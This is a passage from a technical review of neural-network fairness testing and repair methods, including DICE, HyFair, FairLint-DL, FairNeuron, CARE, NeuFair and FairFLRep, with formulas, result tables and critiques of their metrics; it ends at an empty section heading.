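Steps 2 and 3 aim to split the largest group. In the earlier savings example, a man with savings of 9 has an approval probability of 0.996 and the matching woman 0.989, so both are in one group. At savings of 8 the gap grows from 0.007 to 0.018, and at 7 the probabilities are 0.971 and 0.924, which puts the two people in separate groups. DICE can therefore measure progress at each step, while ADF's check detects nothing until savings fall to 4 and the decisions differ.

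The local phase uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to push the highest and lowest groups as far apart as possible. It runs for up to 1,000 iterations and records every input it tries. It changes the attributes with the smallest gradients, much as ADF does, to stay near the starting point.

### How much protected information the networks use

Monjezi and colleagues ran the search for an hour on each of ten networks. For the Census network, they varied sex, race and nine age bands together, giving 90 combinations. Ordinary records produced 13.5 groups on average, while inputs found by the search produced about 36. The Census network used 4.05 of 5.3 available bits (76%), the highest share of the ten. German Credit had the lowest, at 1.61 of 4 bits.

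The measuring method sets the 5.3-bit limit. Ninety combinations could give up to log₂ 90 = 6.5 bits, but a tolerance of 0.025 divides the range from 0 to 1 into only 40 steps, and log₂ 40 = 5.3. A smaller tolerance would raise the limit and probably the result too. The 4.05 bits appear to be an average over the generated inputs. They can't be the worst case, because they correspond to about 17 groups and the search found 36, or 5.2 bits.

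Ranking the cases by bits works well for Census, where only six of 230,593 generated inputs reached the top level, and 29 and 112 reached the next two. It works less well when there are few protected combinations. The Bank Marketing network has only nine age bands, and 5,119 inputs tied for first place because the network gave nearly every band a different score.

### The 15-minute comparison

Monjezi and colleagues also counted ordinary discriminatory instances, testing one protected attribute at a time. They gave each tool 15 minutes per run and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows the counts, in thousands, for five of the 21 cases, with the success rate of the local phase in brackets.

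| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas | ADF | NeuronFair | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 10.4 (10.3%) | 18.2 (18.3%) | 21.6 (19.5%) | 79.0 (74.0%) |
| COMPAS, gender | 12.6 (13.8%) | 17.3 (17.4%) | 15.1 (14.3%) | 40.2 (59.0%) |
| Credit, age | 8.4 (39.8%) | 13.4 (57.4%) | 12.9 (52.5%) | 78.7 (93.6%) |
| Bank, age | 11.0 (38.0%) | 7.9 (34.2%) | 9.2 (36.6%) | 47.4 (87.3%) |
| Students, age | 1.6 (12.8%) | 2.7 (24.1%) | 2.7 (20.8%) | 43.3 (89.3%) |

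DICE found the most discriminatory instances in all 21 cases, from 2.3 to 16 times as many as ADF. Its average success rate was 78.2%, compared with 33.0% for ADF, 29.6% for NeuronFair and 20.6% for Aequitas. It took an average of 57 seconds to find 1,000 instances, while NeuronFair, the next fastest tool, took 135 seconds. DICE took longer to find its first instance (1.46 seconds, compared with 0.03 for Aequitas) because its global phase looks for more groups and doesn't collect discriminatory instances.

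Monjezi and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smoother feedback. As a rough check, dividing the instances each tool found by its success rate gives the number of inputs it generated. For gender on Census, all four tools generated about 100,000 inputs, so DICE's lead came from a higher success rate. For age on the student data, DICE generated about 48,000 inputs and the others 11,000 to 13,000, so part of its lead came from generating inputs faster. The researchers did not run DICE with the feedback switched off, which would have separated the effect of the grouping from that of the change of optimiser.

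The comparison also weakens the case for NeuronFair, which outperformed ADF by a wide margin on most datasets in its own study. When both tools had the same time, ADF found more instances than NeuronFair in 12 of the 21 cases, fewer in seven and the same number in two. Using biased neurons as a guide therefore gave no consistent benefit in this comparison.

### Choosing a layer

Testing every neuron would take too long, so DICE first picks one layer. For each layer i, it measures how far the layer's activations move when only the protected values change, adding up the absolute changes over all neurons. If δᵢ is the largest such distance found for any test case, the score for the layer is

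ρᵢ = (δᵢ − M) / (M + 0.0000001)

where M is the largest distance in any earlier layer. DICE picks the layer with the highest score, which is where sensitivity to the protected attributes rises most. In the Census network this was the second hidden layer, with a score of 9.01, so the distance there was about ten times as large as before.

Taken literally, the formula would always choose the first hidden layer, because Monjezi and colleagues set the distance before it to zero, which makes its score δ₁ divided by a ten-millionth. That layer never appears in the results, so the code presumably leaves it out. The distance also depends on the scale of the activations, as NeuronFair's layer score does. Because DICE intervenes only in the layer it picks, the experiments don't show that other layers matter less.

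Monjezi and colleagues hope the chosen layer will also show where the bias came from. They take a fault in the input layer as a sign of biased training data, and a fault in a deeper layer as a sign of poor training. This inference is weak, because a network trained on biased records stores what it learned in the weights of all its layers.

### Forcing neurons on and off

Within the chosen layer, DICE records each neuron's minimum, maximum and average activation, and the values one and two standard deviations from the average. It then looks for an "on" value above zero and an "off" value near zero that keep the network's accuracy within five percentage points of the original. With the neuron held at each value in turn, DICE counts the score groups for the test cases and calculates

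average causal difference = average k with the neuron on − average k with the neuron off

If the difference is positive, the neuron increases discrimination when it is on, so the suggested repair is to hold it off. If the difference is negative, the suggested repair is to hold the neuron on.

In the Census network, holding neuron 15 off reduced discrimination by 19.6%, and holding neuron 19 on reduced it by 17.6%. Each change lowered accuracy from 88.2% to about 85%. Monjezi and colleagues summarise this as 20% less discrimination for a 3% loss of accuracy, but the 20% refers to the number of groups, which fell from 22.7 to 18.2 with neuron 15 off. Measured in bits, discrimination fell by only about 7%, from 4.5 to 4.2, while the share of wrong decisions rose by about a quarter, from 11.8% to 15%. Monjezi and colleagues don't report whether the changes reduced the number of people whose decisions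 depended on a protected attribute.

The results for all ten networks are below. The brackets show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Layer | Groups before | Best neuron held off | Best neuron held on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 2 | 22.7 | 18.2 (−3.2) | 18.7 (−3.2) |
| COMPAS | 2 | 5.2 | None found | 2.7 (−0.5) |
| German Credit | 5 | 5.1 | 4.6 (−0.8) | 3.5 (−4.4) |
| Credit card default | 2 | 8.1 | 6.7 (−0.5) | 7.7 (−0.1) |
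| Heart disease | 4 | 6.9 | None found | 6.6 (−4.4) |
| Bank Marketing | 3 | 6.0 | 4.3 (−2.2) | 3.2 (−3.0) |
| Diabetes | 2 | 3.9 | 2.9 (−3.7) | 3.6 (−2.8) |
| Students | 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 (−3.0) | 2.3 (−2.0) |
| Medical survey, MEPS15 | 2 | 9.4 | None found | 6.9 (−3.2) |
| Medical survey, MEPS16 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.0 (−0.7) | 6.3 (−1.0) |

The benefit varies widely. Holding one neuron on in the Students network removed 64% of the groups and lowered accuracy by two points, while the heart disease network lost 4.4 points and removed only 5%. The German Credit and Students networks started at 100% accuracy, which again suggests that they had memorised records. If so, the accuracy limit does little to protect new applicants.

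### What the on-off difference measures

An intervention is better evidence than an activation difference because it changes only the neuron. But DICE holds the neuron at one constant for "on" and another for "off", so in both conditions its output is the same for a man and a woman and passes on no protected information. The difference between the conditions therefore measures how the neuron's level affects the rest of the network, and misses any protected information the neuron passed on before it was fixed.

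Shifting everyone's score in the same direction can reduce the number of groups just by making the network more certain about everyone. Suppose a man's score before the logistic function is 0.5 and a woman's is −0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. If holding a neuron on adds 4 to both scores, the probabilities become 0.989 and 0.971 and fall into one group. The gap between their scores is still 1, but the network now approves nearly everyone. The limit on accuracy restricts such shifts but doesn't rule them out, especially where most records have the same label.

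To measure how much protected information a neuron passes on, one would compare the original network with the same network when the neuron is held constant. The published figures suggest that this difference can be larger than the difference between holding the neuron on and holding it off. For neuron 0 in the diabetes network, on and off differ by only 4% of the original number of groups, yet holding it off removes 25% of them. If both figures come from similar test cases, holding it on would remove about 21%, so most of the effect comes from stopping the neuron from varying. For neuron 30 in the MEPS16 network, on and off differ by 0.6%, while holding it off removes 6%. DICE could therefore give a low rank to a neuron that passes on a lot of protected information.

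DICE, like NeuronFair, lacks a control with randomly chosen neurons. The control matters here because DICE tries up to 32 neurons in a layer and reports the best, and one of them would score highest even if none were special.

### Neurons that work together, and unusual activations

Like RUNNER, DICE tests neurons one at a time, so it can miss those that duplicate each other. If two neurons both respond to gender, and a later neuron switches on whenever either of them does, holding one off changes nothing, and the connection shows up only when both are held off. When two neurons' responses to gender cancel out, holding one constant creates discrimination that wasn't there before.

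For the same reason, the effects of neurons 15 and 19 in the Census network can't be added to predict a 37% reduction. Monjezi and colleagues did not hold both neurons at once. A layer of 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion possible subsets, too many to try. In a talk later that year, *Debugging Machine Learning for Fairness*, Tan (2023) described the group's next project as a random search for a good subset of neurons to drop.

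Another problem is that DICE could force a neuron to a value it never outputs. Suppose a neuron that replaces negative values with zero outputs 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the other 10%. Its average output is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so the values two standard deviations below and above the average are −5 and 7. The neuron can't output −5, and it doesn't output 7 for anyone. DICE requires the off value to be near zero, which should exclude −5, but DICE could still use 7 as the on value.

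Setting a neuron to a common value can still produce an unusual combination of activations. If a neuron is on only for people with large capital gains, forcing it on for everyone else gives the later layers a combination that never occurred in training. The accuracy check shows that the network still works on the dataset as a whole, but it is less informative about the test cases, which were generated by the search and may already be unusual. Using the neuron's activation for the same person's counterfactual would be less disruptive, because the value would at least come from a closely related input.

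### What the worst cases have in common

Later work by members of the same group concentrates on severe cases. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of rare extremes to estimate how large the gap between counterfactuals can get, which a count of groups doesn't measure. For one COMPAS network, the average gap was 0.02 and the extreme gap was 0.11. With a threshold of 0.05, the study found discrimination in 19 of 40 cases using the extreme gap and in 10 using the average. A network can look fair on average while treating a few people very unequally. Prevalence figures, such as *FairQuant*'s percentage of people whom a network provably treats fairly, don't show how badly the network treats the rest.

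Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) went on to study what the worst cases have in common in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*. They call a network k-discriminant if changing only a person's protected attributes produces k distinct score groups. Their tool, HyFair, uses groups 0.05 wide, so k can be at most 20. It first uses an exact solver to find a person with at least two groups, then runs a randomised search for the largest k. On one Census network with 90 protected combinations, the search found 2,245 discriminatory instances on average, but only about four had the maximum k of 19.

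HyFair then builds an explanation:

1. Generate 5,000 variations of the worst inputs and count the score groups for each.
2. Label the top 5% "high" and the rest "low".
3. Train a decision tree to separate the two using only unprotected attributes. Each path to a "high" leaf is a list of conditions.
4. Generate inputs that break those conditions, and keep the rule only if their average k is much lower.

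One rule for this Census network covers people who are not living with a spouse, work more than 39 and at most 64 hours a week, have capital gains of no more than $11,000, and have certain types of employer and countries of origin. Inputs that satisfied the network's rules had 11.7 groups on average, compared with 2.5 for those that didn't. The rules give a developer a region to investigate, whereas DICE gives only a list of people or neurons.

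The rule doesn't explain why the region is sensitive. It lists the United States, Cambodia, England, Puerto Rico, Canada and Germany, a grouping that looks more like an accident of coding or sampling than a reason. Akash and colleagues warn that decision trees may not reveal causes. They also compared their rules with LIME, adapted to explain several inputs at once. On this network, changing the features LIME selected reduced k by 9.1, almost the same as the 9.2 for HyFair's rules. HyFair's rules have the advantage of covering a wider region, while LIME's explanation applies to a single point.

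Akash and colleagues tried two repairs on 18 networks. One uses the rules as guardrails, so the system refuses to score anyone who matches them. For the Census network above, this cut the discriminatory instances from 2,245 to 955 and the maximum k from 19 to 18.2. They don't report how many real applicants the system would refuse to score, and a rule covering unmarried Americans in ordinary full-time jobs could exclude many of them.

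The other repair is to retrain the network on the instances found. In the paper's table, retraining without guardrails reduced the number of instances in 12 of the 18 networks, but the maximum k fell in only four and rose in six. In one Census network, the number of instances rose from 2,072 to 3,089, and the number at the maximum k rose from 9 to 1,255. Retraining can therefore make discrimination rarer while leaving the worst cases as bad or worse, and a developer who looks only at the sampled discrimination rate wouldn't notice.

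### FairLint-DL: the method in a code editor

FairLint-DL, by Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, puts much of DICE into an extension for Visual Studio Code. A developer right-clicks a data file and chooses the label and the protected attributes. The tool trains a small network on the data, measures how much the network discriminates, searches for discriminatory instances and tests individual neurons. Training takes about 77 seconds the first time, and the analysis takes about 12.

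The results describe this stand-in network, or proxy. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that the developer's own model may behave differently, so the tool can warn about a dataset but can't show that a finished product is fair.

A more serious problem is the formula for Shannon QID. FairLint-DL averages the network's predictions over all versions of a person and computes the entropy of that average:

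QID = −Σ_y P̄(y) · log₂ P̄(y)

Here P̄(y) is the average probability of label y. If the network gives every version of a person a probability of 0.5, the protected attributes have no effect, yet the formula gives 1 bit, the maximum. If it gives every version 0.9, the result is 0.47 bits. The formula as printed therefore measures the network's total uncertainty, including uncertainty unrelated to the protected attributes. FairLint-DL counts anything above 0.1 bits as discriminatory, and a network unaffected by the protected attributes exceeds that threshold whenever its probability is between about 0.013 and 0.987.

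The formula also needs to subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions, so that the result is zero whenever all versions of a person get the same prediction. If the prediction is 0.62 for the male version and 0.38 for the female version, this subtraction lowers the result from 1 bit to about 0.04 bits.

This changes how to interpret the tool's results:

| Dataset | Mean QID | Share above 0.1 bits | Mean lowest-to-highest ratio |
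|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.619 bits | 96.0% | 0.581 |
| German Credit | 0.935 bits | 100% | 0.939 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.284 bits | 51.6% | 0.815 |

The last column divides the lowest probability of the positive label among a person's versions by the highest. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari treat this ratio as a measure of group fairness and use German Credit to show that individual and group measures can disagree. But their formula calculates the ratio for each person, so it is an individual measure too. A ratio of 0.939 means that protected attributes hardly change the prediction. A simpler explanation for the high QID is that the proxy, which is only 68.5% accurate on this dataset, is probably unsure about nearly everyone. If it gave every applicant a 65% chance of good credit, regardless of age and sex, QID would be 0.93 bits.

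The Census ratio of 0.581 is better evidence that protected attributes matter, although a ratio can exaggerate differences between small probabilities. It doesn't support the conclusion that the prediction changes for nearly every individual, because neither the ratio nor the QID measures how many labels change. FairLint-DL's figures also aren't comparable with DICE's, because its min-entropy is lower than its Shannon entropy on all three datasets, while in DICE min-entropy is never lower.

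On Census, FairLint-DL picked out the second hidden layer, as DICE did, and Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari note the match. FairLint-DL found the largest effects in neurons 30, 17 and 8, none of which is among the six that DICE listed. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, and the same number can refer to a neuron with a different role each time a network is trained, so the mismatch isn't evidence against either tool. For the same reason, a list of neurons linked to bias applies only to the trained network it came from.

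### Tracing a decision to training labels

Changing the training data is a more direct way to test whether it is at fault. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a few training labels that, if flipped, would reverse the prediction for one person. They flip up to 0.1% of the labels, which for Census is at most 28 of 27,132, then retrain the network and check the prediction. If it changes, they call the altered data a counterfactual dataset.

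There are far too many possible sets of labels to try, so the method ranks the training records in two ways. The first treats the network as if it were a linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

A formula gives the weights z directly from the data, and a label with a large weight has a large influence. The second ranking compares activations by counting the hidden neurons that are on for both the training record and the person in question, or off for both, with more weight given to neurons near the output. The method averages the two scores, flips the top label and retrains, then tries larger sets of labels until the prediction changes or it reaches the limit.

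On three small datasets, Kim and colleagues allowed only one flip and checked the results by trying every eligible label. For German Credit, 38 of 182 people had a prediction that flipping a single label could reverse, and the method found all 38. On four larger datasets, it succeeded for 9% to 22% of the people tested. On Census, one of the four, it succeeded for 44 of 200 people, while random flips succeeded for 15. Influence functions, the usual way to estimate how much a training record matters, took 1 to 70 hours per person on a dataset of 389 training records.

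These results show that many predictions depend on very few labels, but they don't show that those labels were biased. The method would find the same dependence if every label were correct. To call a decision biased, an auditor would need separate evidence, such as a record that a loan officer had marked a reliable borrower as a bad risk. Kim and colleagues leave it to domain experts to decide which labels to suspect.

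Some of these predictions may also be fragile for reasons unrelated to the labels. Kim and colleagues fixed the random seed so that only the labels differed between training runs. They don't report how many of the same predictions would change with the original labels and a new seed. If about as many changed, the method would mostly be finding people whose predictions vary between training runs even when the labels stay the same.

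## FairNeuron, NeuFair and FairFLRep: repairing a network at the neurons blamed

DICE tests a neuron by holding its output fixed. Repair tools permanently change the parts of the network they identify as sources of bias, to reduce discrimination without losing much accuracy. FairNeuron retrains the network and treats some records differently from the rest, NeuFair switches neurons off, and FairFLRep searches for new weights. Two other tools, CARE and Faire, also work on individual neurons.

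### The target is group fairness

The developers of FairNeuron, NeuFair and FairFLRep all measured success by comparing groups. They used four main measures:

- The demographic parity difference is the same as Themis's group score, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.
- The demographic parity ratio divides one of these rates by the other, so 1 means equality.
- The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates, meaning the share of people with a favourable true label who also get a favourable decision.
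- The equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates.

An improvement in any of these does not show that individual discrimination has fallen, and a repair can even produce the improvement by increasing such discrimination. Suppose a network ignores gender and approves loans for everyone with savings of at least 5, which 60% of men and 40% of women have. A repair could close the gap by lowering the threshold for women to 4. A woman with savings of 4 would then get the loan, while a man with the same record would not. Ruling this out requires counting, before and after the repair, the counterfactual pairs that get different decisions. None of the three evaluations relies on such a count.

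### FairNeuron: retraining on people with rare paths

FairNeuron assumes that a biased network uses protected attributes only in a small part of its connections, because relying on them everywhere would make it inaccurate. It looks for the training records that depend on this part:

1. Calculate each neuron's average activation over the training data.
2. For one record, subtract these averages from the activations.
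3. Start at the output neuron and work backwards. Each incoming connection contributes its weight times the adjusted activation behind it. Keep the largest contributions until their sum exceeds a fraction γ of the neuron's own value, then do the same for each neuron reached. The connections kept are the record's path.
4. Count the records that share each path. If a path has less than a fraction θ of the most common path's count, treat its records as biased.

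In the paper's example γ is 0.8 and the output neuron has a value of 9, so the contributions must exceed 7.2. One connection contributes 12, so the path follows that connection alone. Further back, a neuron with a value of 6 needs more than 4.8 and has two inputs contributing 3 each, so the path includes both. In another example, 40 records follow four paths, with counts of 25, 10, 3 and 2. With θ at 0.3 the cut-off is 7.5, so FairNeuron marks the five records on the two rarest paths. (The printed pseudocode has the two groups of records the wrong way round, but the text and the example agree.)

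This procedure does not use the protected attribute. FairNeuron marks a path because it is rare, and a path can be rare because a person has an unusual job or combination of features. In one plotted case, the most common path had 47 records and the cut-off was 1.41, so the marked records were those that shared their path with no other record. FairNeuron would not mark the most common path even if gender influenced it. The argument about accuracy is also weak, because the labels may reflect discrimination, in which case using gender helps the network predict them.

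To repair the network, FairNeuron continues training it on all the records but applies dropout only to the marked ones. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. The paths therefore determine which records get dropout, but not which neurons it switches off.

*FairNeuron* reports averages over ten runs on networks with three hidden layers. The protected attribute is race for COMPAS and gender for the other two datasets.

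| Dataset | Accuracy | Parity difference | Parity ratio | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.839 → 0.832 | 0.079 → 0.020 | 0.609 → 0.869 | 0.102 → 0.031 |
| German Credit | 0.734 → 0.744 | 0.048 → 0.047 | 0.407 → 0.834 | 0.142 → 0.112 |
| COMPAS | 0.621 → 0.799 | 0.341 → 0.013 | 1.860 → 1.021 | 0.095 → 0.058 |

The Census result is good on all three fairness measures. On German Credit, the ratio doubled but the difference hardly changed. This would happen if the two groups' rates of positive predictions rose from roughly 8% and 3% to 28% and 24%, because the gap would stay about the same size but be smaller relative to the rates. FAD, an adversarial training baseline, achieved a difference of zero on this dataset by giving almost nobody the positive label.

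On COMPAS, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points, which is a lot for a fairness repair and suggests that the original network was poorly trained. The paper attributes such gains to less overfitting. Applying dropout to randomly chosen records still brought accuracy to 0.749, which supports a simpler explanation for most of the gain. But the parity difference stayed at 0.325 with random records, compared with 0.013 for the marked ones. So the choice of records mattered for fairness on this dataset, even if not for the reason behind the method.

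The COMPAS baseline is also questionable, because its four figures are identical to those in another table for a network trained with dropout on every record. Either one row is a copying error or the "unrepaired" network had already been trained with dropout. Ordinary training gave an even larger parity difference, 0.733.

FairNeuron took 254 seconds to repair the Census network, compared with 116 for ordinary training and 1,440 for a single iteration of Ethical Adversaries, another adversarial method. Choosing γ and θ took nearly half of FairNeuron's time.

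### CARE: intervene, then search for weights

CARE chooses neurons by intervention, as DICE does, but then adjusts their weights. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, hold a hidden neuron v at a value β, run the network on many counterfactual pairs, and average the gap in the probability f of the favourable label:

score(v) = E[ |f(x) − f(x′)| ] with v held at β

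They repeat this for every hidden neuron and select about 10% of the neurons, those with the highest scores.

This formula can rank the neuron most responsible for discrimination last. If all the information about gender passes through a single neuron, holding that neuron constant gives both members of every pair the same probability, so its score is zero. A high score means that a lot of discrimination remains while the neuron is fixed, so other neurons must be passing on the information. CARE could avoid the problem by comparing each score with the gap in the original network, but the formula does not include that step.

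For the repair, CARE uses particle swarm optimisation. Each of 20 "particles" is a full set of candidate weights for the selected neurons. At every step, a particle continues partly in its previous direction and also moves towards two points, the best weights it has tried so far and the best that any particle has tried. CARE looks for weights that minimise

(1 − α) · U + α · (1 − accuracy)

where U is the share of sampled counterfactual pairs that get different labels. A higher α gives more weight to accuracy. Sun and colleagues set it separately for each case, between 0.1 and 0.8. The search stops when the network meets the fairness target, after ten steps without improvement, or after 100 steps.

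CARE's search therefore reduces individual discrimination directly, but the published results give the gap between groups:

| Network and attribute | Group gap | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 4.31% → 1.19% | 0.88 → 0.85 | 314 s |
| Census, age | 3.31% → 2.30% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 276 s |
| Census, gender | 1.30% → 0.70% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 240 s |
| Credit, age | 6.59% → 0.05% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 221 s |
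| Credit, gender | 5.24% → 3.74% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 129 s |
| Bank, age | 5.44% → 0.28% | 0.92 → 0.91 | 435 s |

The average reduction is 61.9%. Sun and colleagues measured the gap on generated people whose other features do not depend on the protected attribute. Any gap must therefore come from pairs of people who differ only in that attribute but get different decisions. Differences that favour men can cancel out differences that favour women, so the final gap for gender on Census means that at least 0.7% of pairs still get different decisions, and the true share could be much higher.

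### Faire: dampening some neurons and promoting others

Faire aims at individual fairness. Its idea comes from program repair, where a tool can fix a fault by generating a new condition for existing code. Faire copies the biased network and retrains the copy to predict the protected attribute. It then uses the attribution method DeepLIFT to compare the same neurons in the two networks, and sorts them into those that represent protected features and those that represent other features. An added layer dampens the activations of the protected-feature neurons and promotes those of the others.

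Li, Xie and colleagues report in *Faire* that this method effectively repairs individual discriminatory instances. According to the project page, *Repairing Fairness of Neural Networks via Neuron Condition Synthesis*, the method does not need a collection of such instances, so a developer can use it without first running ADF or a similar search.

The criterion has the same weakness as the frozen-feature test for race in X-ray networks. A neuron that helps the copy predict gender may have no effect on the original network's decisions. Sorting neurons into two groups also hides the fact that many carry both kinds of information. If a neuron responds to both gender and working hours, dampening it removes some information about each.

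A few related tools also change selected neurons. Li and colleagues report that RUNNER, which estimates each neuron's effect from gradients, cut the average computing overhead from 341.7 to 29.65 seconds. FaVeR, which Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues present in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, combines repair with verification. It repeatedly looks for highly sensitive neurons and adjusts their weights, and it too aims to improve individual fairness.

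### Two neurons that look harmless one at a time

A tool that tests neurons one at a time, as DICE does, can miss neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose a loan network adds a person's savings, in thousands, to the outputs of two hidden neurons, A and B, and approves anyone whose total is at least 5. Each neuron outputs 3 for a man and 0 for a woman. Everyone has savings between 2 and 9.

| Switched off | Man with savings of 2 | Woman with savings of 2 | Savings at which decisions differ |
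|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, approved | 2, rejected | 2, 3 and 4 |
| A | 5, approved | 2, rejected | 2, 3 and 4 |
| B | 5, approved | 2, rejected | 2, 3 and 4 |
| A and B | 2, rejected | 2, rejected | None |

If savings are spread evenly in both groups, the original network approves all the men and 62.5% of the women. Switching off either neuron alone changes no decisions, so a ranking based on the effect of removing one neuron gives both a score of zero. Switching off both lowers the men's approval rate to 62.5% and removes all the discrimination.

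Other single-neuron criteria do better in this example. NeuronFair would flag A and B because both respond strongly to gender. A gradient would flag them too, since a small increase in either neuron's outgoing weight raises the total for every man but for no woman. But activation differences also flag neurons that have no effect on the output, and gradients are accurate only for small changes. The alternative is to test sets of neurons together, which means trying only three sets here but about 10⁷⁷ in a network with 256 hidden neurons.

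### NeuFair: searching for a set to switch off

Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *NEUFAIR*, search this space with simulated annealing. Their tool does not retrain the network or change the remaining weights. It keeps a list with a 1 for every neuron that is off and a 0 for every neuron that is on. At each step it flips one random entry and calculates

cost = E + 3 · E₀ · [1 if F1 < 0.98 · F1₀, otherwise 0]

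where E is the new equalized odds difference and E₀ and F1₀ are the original network's values. F1 is a measure of predictive performance that ignores correct negative predictions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The F1 score is a useful safeguard because 88% of the records in Bank Marketing are negative. A network that predicts "no" for everyone would be 88% accurate and count as perfectly fair, but its F1 score would be zero (or undefined) because it would have no true positives.

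Suppose the original network has a gap of 10% and an F1 score of 0.600, so the limit is 0.588. A set of neurons that leaves a gap of 4% and an F1 of 0.590 has an objective value of 0.04. Another set leaves a gap of 1%, but its F1 of 0.500 is below the limit, so its objective value is 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31 and the search will usually avoid it.

NeuFair always accepts a change that lowers the cost or leaves it the same. It accepts an increase of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls slowly during the search. An increase of 0.02 has a 67% chance of acceptance at T = 0.05 and a 2% chance at T = 0.005. This helps NeuFair find groups of neurons that work together. In the loan example, switching off A changes nothing, so NeuFair accepts it and can then try B. If switching off A alone raised the cost, a search that accepted only improvements could never reach the pair by starting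 with A, but annealing sometimes would.

The networks had two or three hidden layers and between 48 and 384 hidden neurons. NeuFair had to switch off at least two neurons, and the maximum ranged from 20 to 135 depending on the network. Each search ran for an hour. Dasu and colleagues trained ten versions of each network and used separate data for the search and the final test. They also tried switching off each neuron on its own and reported the results for the best one. The gaps below are from the test data, in percent.

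| Dataset and attribute | Original gap | Best single neuron off | Set of neurons off | F1, original and with set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | 11.6 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 0.667, 0.652 |
| Census, race | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 0.667, 0.656 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.967, 0.954 |
| COMPAS, race | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.967, 0.954 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 14.7 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 0.553, 0.537 |
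| Credit card default, sex | 9.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 0.530, 0.519 |
| Medical survey (MEPS16), race | 20.6 | 19.2 | 8.4 | 0.533, 0.507 |

Sets of neurons beat single neurons in every row, and the difference is largest for the medical survey. The single-neuron column is a fair test of switching neurons off one at a time. Dasu and colleagues present it as the best that DICE could achieve, which isn't quite right because DICE can also hold a neuron *on*, and this often worked better in the DICE experiments.

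The repairs worked much better on the data used for the search. For Bank Marketing, the gap fell to 0.9% on that data but only to 7.3% on the test data. With so many sets to choose from, the search can find one that happens to suit the people in that sample. For sex on COMPAS, where the original gap was small, the average repair made the test result slightly worse.

Accuracy rose on three datasets, including Bank Marketing (from 84.0% to 88.8%) and the medical survey (from 78.8% to 85.3%). Dasu and colleagues explain that switching off neurons makes the networks predict "no" more often, which raises accuracy when most of the correct answers are "no". The size of this shift can be roughly estimated from the published averages for Bank Marketing, where about 12% of clients take the deposit. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the original network identified about 82% of these clients and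 the repaired one about 54%, while the false positive rate fell from about 16% to 6.5%.

Part of the improvement in fairness may come from the same shift. If one group has a false positive rate of 20% and another 10%, halving both cuts the gap from ten points to five, although the first group's rate is still twice the second's. The F1 limit does not prevent this, because fewer false positives can offset the loss of true positives in the F1 score.

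### FairFLRep: ranking the weights in the last layer

FairFLRep works on individual weights and considers only those that feed the output layer. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, adapted it from Arachne, a tool for repairing ordinary misclassifications. For each weight they calculate two quantities:

- The gradient loss is the rate at which the network's loss changes with the weight.
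- The forward impact is the weight's share of the total input to an output neuron, multiplied by that neuron's effect on the final output.

They do this separately for the disadvantaged group (d) and the favoured group (f), and for records that the network gets wrong and right. If g is one of the two quantities, a weight's score for it is

score = W_wrong · g(wrong, d) / (1 + g(wrong, f)) − W_right · g(right, d) / (1 + g(right, f))

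A weight scores highly if it is closely involved in errors about the disadvantaged group but only slightly involved in correct predictions for them. The factors W_wrong and W_right measure how unequal the errors are. In the paper's example, a network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men. If its four errors were spread evenly, each group would have two. Dividing expected errors by actual errors gives 2/3 for women and 2 for men, and their ratio, 3, is W_wrong. The same calculation for correct predictions gives W_right = 2.

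Each weight now has two scores, and FairFLRep keeps the weights that no other weight beats on both. With scores of (5, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 4), it drops only (2, 2), because (3, 3) is better on both. It then runs a particle swarm search over all the remaining weights together, with 100 particles and up to 100 steps. The search minimises a group measure chosen by the user. Unlike CARE's search, it ignores accuracy.

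When the protected attribute is not the label, FairFLRep divides the records by label instead of by errors. But in some of the experiments gender is both the protected attribute and the label, because the networks predict a person's gender from a photograph. The usual definitions of group fairness make little sense there. Statistical parity would require the network to call equal shares of women and men "male", a test that a perfect classifier fails completely. Equal error rates for women and men are a sensible aim here, and the paper reports accuracy for each group.

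Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on two image networks, the large VGG16 and the small LeNet-5, using four sets of face photographs, and on a small convolutional network using Census, COMPAS, student and medical data. They ran every repair 30 times and compared FairFLRep with Arachne and with two hybrids that choose the weights by other methods but keep FairFLRep's search. On the tabular data, they also compared it with retraining on generated discriminatory instances.

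The most detailed comparison covers gender prediction on the photographs, with 32 combinations of dataset, network and fairness measure. FairFLRep was fairer than Arachne in 29 of them and less fair in the other three. It was less accurate in 19 and more accurate in ten. Fairness improved partly because the two groups' accuracies moved closer together. In one case, VGG16 reached a median of 70% for women and 72% for men, which is balanced but low for this kind of task. On the tabular data, FairFLRep had the smallest gaps for most datasets and measures, without a large loss of overall accuracy.

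Openja and colleagues report that FairFLRep also repairs networks faster than the baselines. Restricting the search to the last layer reduces the number of weights to search, but the repair can then only change how the output uses the features that earlier layers compute, not remove gender from those features.

### What a successful repair proves

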